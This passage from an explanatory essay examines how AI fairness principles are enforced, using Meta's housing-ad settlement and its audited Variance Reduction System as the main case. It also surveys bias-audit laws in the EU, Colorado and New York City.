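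*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) uses the dispute over COMPAS to argue that auditors can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data unless someone has specified the fairness criterion. If a company's fairness principle names no measure, the company can answer almost any audit of a decision-making system by pointing to a different measure.

### Can anyone sue over a principle?

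A company's published principle does not by itself give users a legal right. A rejected job applicant can't sue merely because Microsoft has said that AI systems should treat people fairly. She would need a law that prohibits what happened to her, such as a law against job discrimination.

Consumer law generally prohibits companies from deceiving the public about their products, so a false claim about fairness could be illegal even where no law requires the product to be fair.

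A company's public statements can carry serious legal risk. *Meta loses New Mexico Facebook trial as jury finds 43.9 million violations* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a case about 26 public statements that Meta made between 2010 and 2021. At up to $5,000 per violation, the penalty could in theory reach $219.5 billion, though a judge will set the amount. Whether a fairness principle carries the same risk depends on its wording.

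Someone who alleges deception has to show that a statement was misleading. "AI systems should treat all people fairly" is a view about how things ought to be, so a biased product doesn't make it false. Meta's statement that it "adheres to" its principles is about what the company does, but a court would first have to decide what adhering to "Fairness & Inclusion" means. It would be much easier to disprove a claim that a camera's failure rates for darker and lighter skin differ by less than 2 percentage points.

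Deception law therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague principles. A legal duty to publish results would weaken that reason, because the company could no longer avoid risk by leaving them out.

### Meta's housing settlement

A lawsuit gave Meta a far more precise duty than its principles did. On 21 June 2022 the US government sued the company under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, the complaint alleged discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin.

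The government objected to three parts of Meta's advertising system. According to Reuters (2022), it said Meta had encouraged advertisers to target users by features such as race, religion and sex. It also objected to "Special Ad Audience", a tool that showed adverts to people who resembled a group the advertiser already had in mind. Finally, it alleged that Meta's algorithms used data related to sex and race to predict who would find an advert relevant, so the people who saw a housing advert differed from those the advertiser had made eligible to see it.

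The allegation about the algorithms was the most novel, because a landlord could aim an ad at everyone in a city and still reach mostly one group. Banning discriminatory targeting would not have solved that problem.

Meta settled at once, denying wrongdoing, and paid $115,054, the largest civil penalty the law allowed. It stopped using Special Ad Audience for housing adverts and agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options that directly describe or relate to the protected traits. It also agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts the audience for housing adverts.

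In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets, which covered the vast majority of Meta's housing adverts. By the end of that year, Meta had to reduce the difference between the eligible and actual audiences to 10% or less in 91.7% of those adverts when comparing by sex, and in 81.0% when comparing by estimated race or ethnicity.

The earlier job advert, which reached 400 of 1,000 women and 600 of 1,000 men, helps to show how strict this limit is. Women made up 50% of the eligible audience but 40% of those who saw it. For a housing advert, that 10-point difference would just have met the limit, although women were only two thirds as likely as men to see it. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio that low would count as evidence of adverse impact in hiring.

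The targets also allow 83 of every 1,000 covered adverts to miss the limit for sex by any amount, and 190 to do so for race or ethnicity. Each advert counts once, however many people see it, so Meta could meet the target for sex even if the 83 failures reached more people than the other 917 adverts combined.

For all these weaknesses, the settlement answers questions that Facebook's 2021 pillar left open.

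| Question | Facebook's pillar | Housing settlement |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | All products | Housing adverts |
| What should be equal? | How well products work "for all people" | The make-up of the eligible and actual audiences |
| Which groups count? | Everyone | Groups by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity |
| What limit applies? | None beyond the word "equally" | 10%, for a stated share of adverts |
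| Who checks? | Nobody in particular | An outside reviewer, the government and a court |

The settlement is much narrower than the pillar, and narrower even than the government's complaint. The complaint named disability, religion and family status, but the published targets cover none of them. The reason may be partly practical, since disability is so hard to infer. A landlord's advert could meet both targets and still reach very few disabled people.

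### Who checked Meta's figures?

Meta and the government chose a consulting firm, Guidehouse, to verify that the system met its targets. Meta had to give Guidehouse regular compliance reports and any information it needed, and the court could settle disputes over access. Few outside auditors have access like this. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, could only send photographs to a program and record the answers.

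In its first report, Guidehouse said it had itself calculated the audience differences for each housing advert, separately for sex and for estimated race or ethnicity. In a later report, it described checks on how Meta sampled the eligible audience, estimated people's race and added up how many times an advert appeared.

These checks could catch an arithmetical mistake or a false report, but they couldn't correct errors in the estimates of race. As in the hiring case, those errors could make the difference in an advert's audience look smaller than it was. Guidehouse examined how sensitive the results were to the cut-off for assigning people to groups and to the noise Meta added for privacy, though it used synthetic data.

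Guidehouse had issued five reports when the Justice Department last updated its page on the case, in January 2025. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta no longer has to prove to an outsider that it meets the targets. Meta may still run the system voluntarily, but users can't easily tell how well it works.

### Did the settlement help the people it was meant to help?

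*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested Meta's system from outside with real adverts. The study found that the system reduced the differences between audiences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

Suppose a landlord has $100 to spend on an advert. At 5 cents per person, it reaches 2,000 people. If the system raises the price to 6 cents, the advert reaches about 1,670. The audience may be better balanced, but over 300 fewer people learn about the flat, and some of those who no longer see the advert may belong to the group the settlement was meant to protect.

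The researchers also criticised the settlement for counting how often an advert appears rather than how many people see it. If 600 men see an advert once each and 200 women see it three times each, men and women each account for 600 appearances. The audience looks evenly split by that count, although three times as many men as women have seen the advert.

The settlement also permits levelling down, which means reducing a difference by giving the better-served group less. In the example with 400 women and 600 men, Meta could stop showing the advert once it had reached 400 of each. That would remove the difference without showing the advert to any more women.

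A third criticism is that Meta can choose to apply the system only to small advertisers. This appears to conflict with the Justice Department's announcement that the system would operate on all housing adverts. Part of the discrepancy may be because the targets applied to "the vast majority" of adverts rather than all of them. If the system excludes large landlords, it may miss many of the homes on offer.

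Numerical targets can still be useful despite these faults. The researchers could identify the faults because the settlement specified what Meta had to measure, which the pillar never did. They also designed an alternative that, in their tests, showed adverts to more people in every group and cost advertisers less, so the extra cost came from Meta's design and was not necessary for fairness. A better settlement could have counted the people who saw an advert rather than the number of times it appeared, and set a minimum reach for each group.

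### Laws that require companies to look for bias

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination whether or not a computer is involved. Newer laws are meant to make companies look for bias before anyone sues, but as of late 2026 most of these duties are delayed, weakened or poorly enforced.

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to examine their data for possible bias. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules. Those for hiring and other listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That could help teams like the one in an earlier study that had no approved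 way to learn which groups people belonged to.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments, but it never took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that its replacement, due to start on 1 January 2027, drops both duties. Companies will instead have to keep records and tell people about automated tools used in important decisions. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and that a lawsuit by xAI had suspended enforcement as of October.

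The new Colorado law may still help a rejected applicant. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says companies will have to explain AI-assisted decisions to the people affected, and developers and their customers can't use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. But an explanation of one decision can't reveal a gap in outcomes between groups. The applicant might learn that a career break counted against her without learning that the model rejects women more often than men.

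New York City is the only one of the three that already requires bias tests in hiring. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated hiring tool must obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary comparing selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If groups A and B in the hiring case were men and women, the employer would have to publish the ratio of 0.53. It could still use the model, because the law sets no minimum ratio, though publishing the ratio might prompt a discrimination claim.

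In December 2025 New York State's comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

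According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the responsible city agency has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive in general. This is a reason to expect better enforcement of the hiring law, but it doesn't yet show that enforcement has improved. For now, a rejected applicant in New York can look up how often a hiring tool selects people like her if the employer has obeyed the law.
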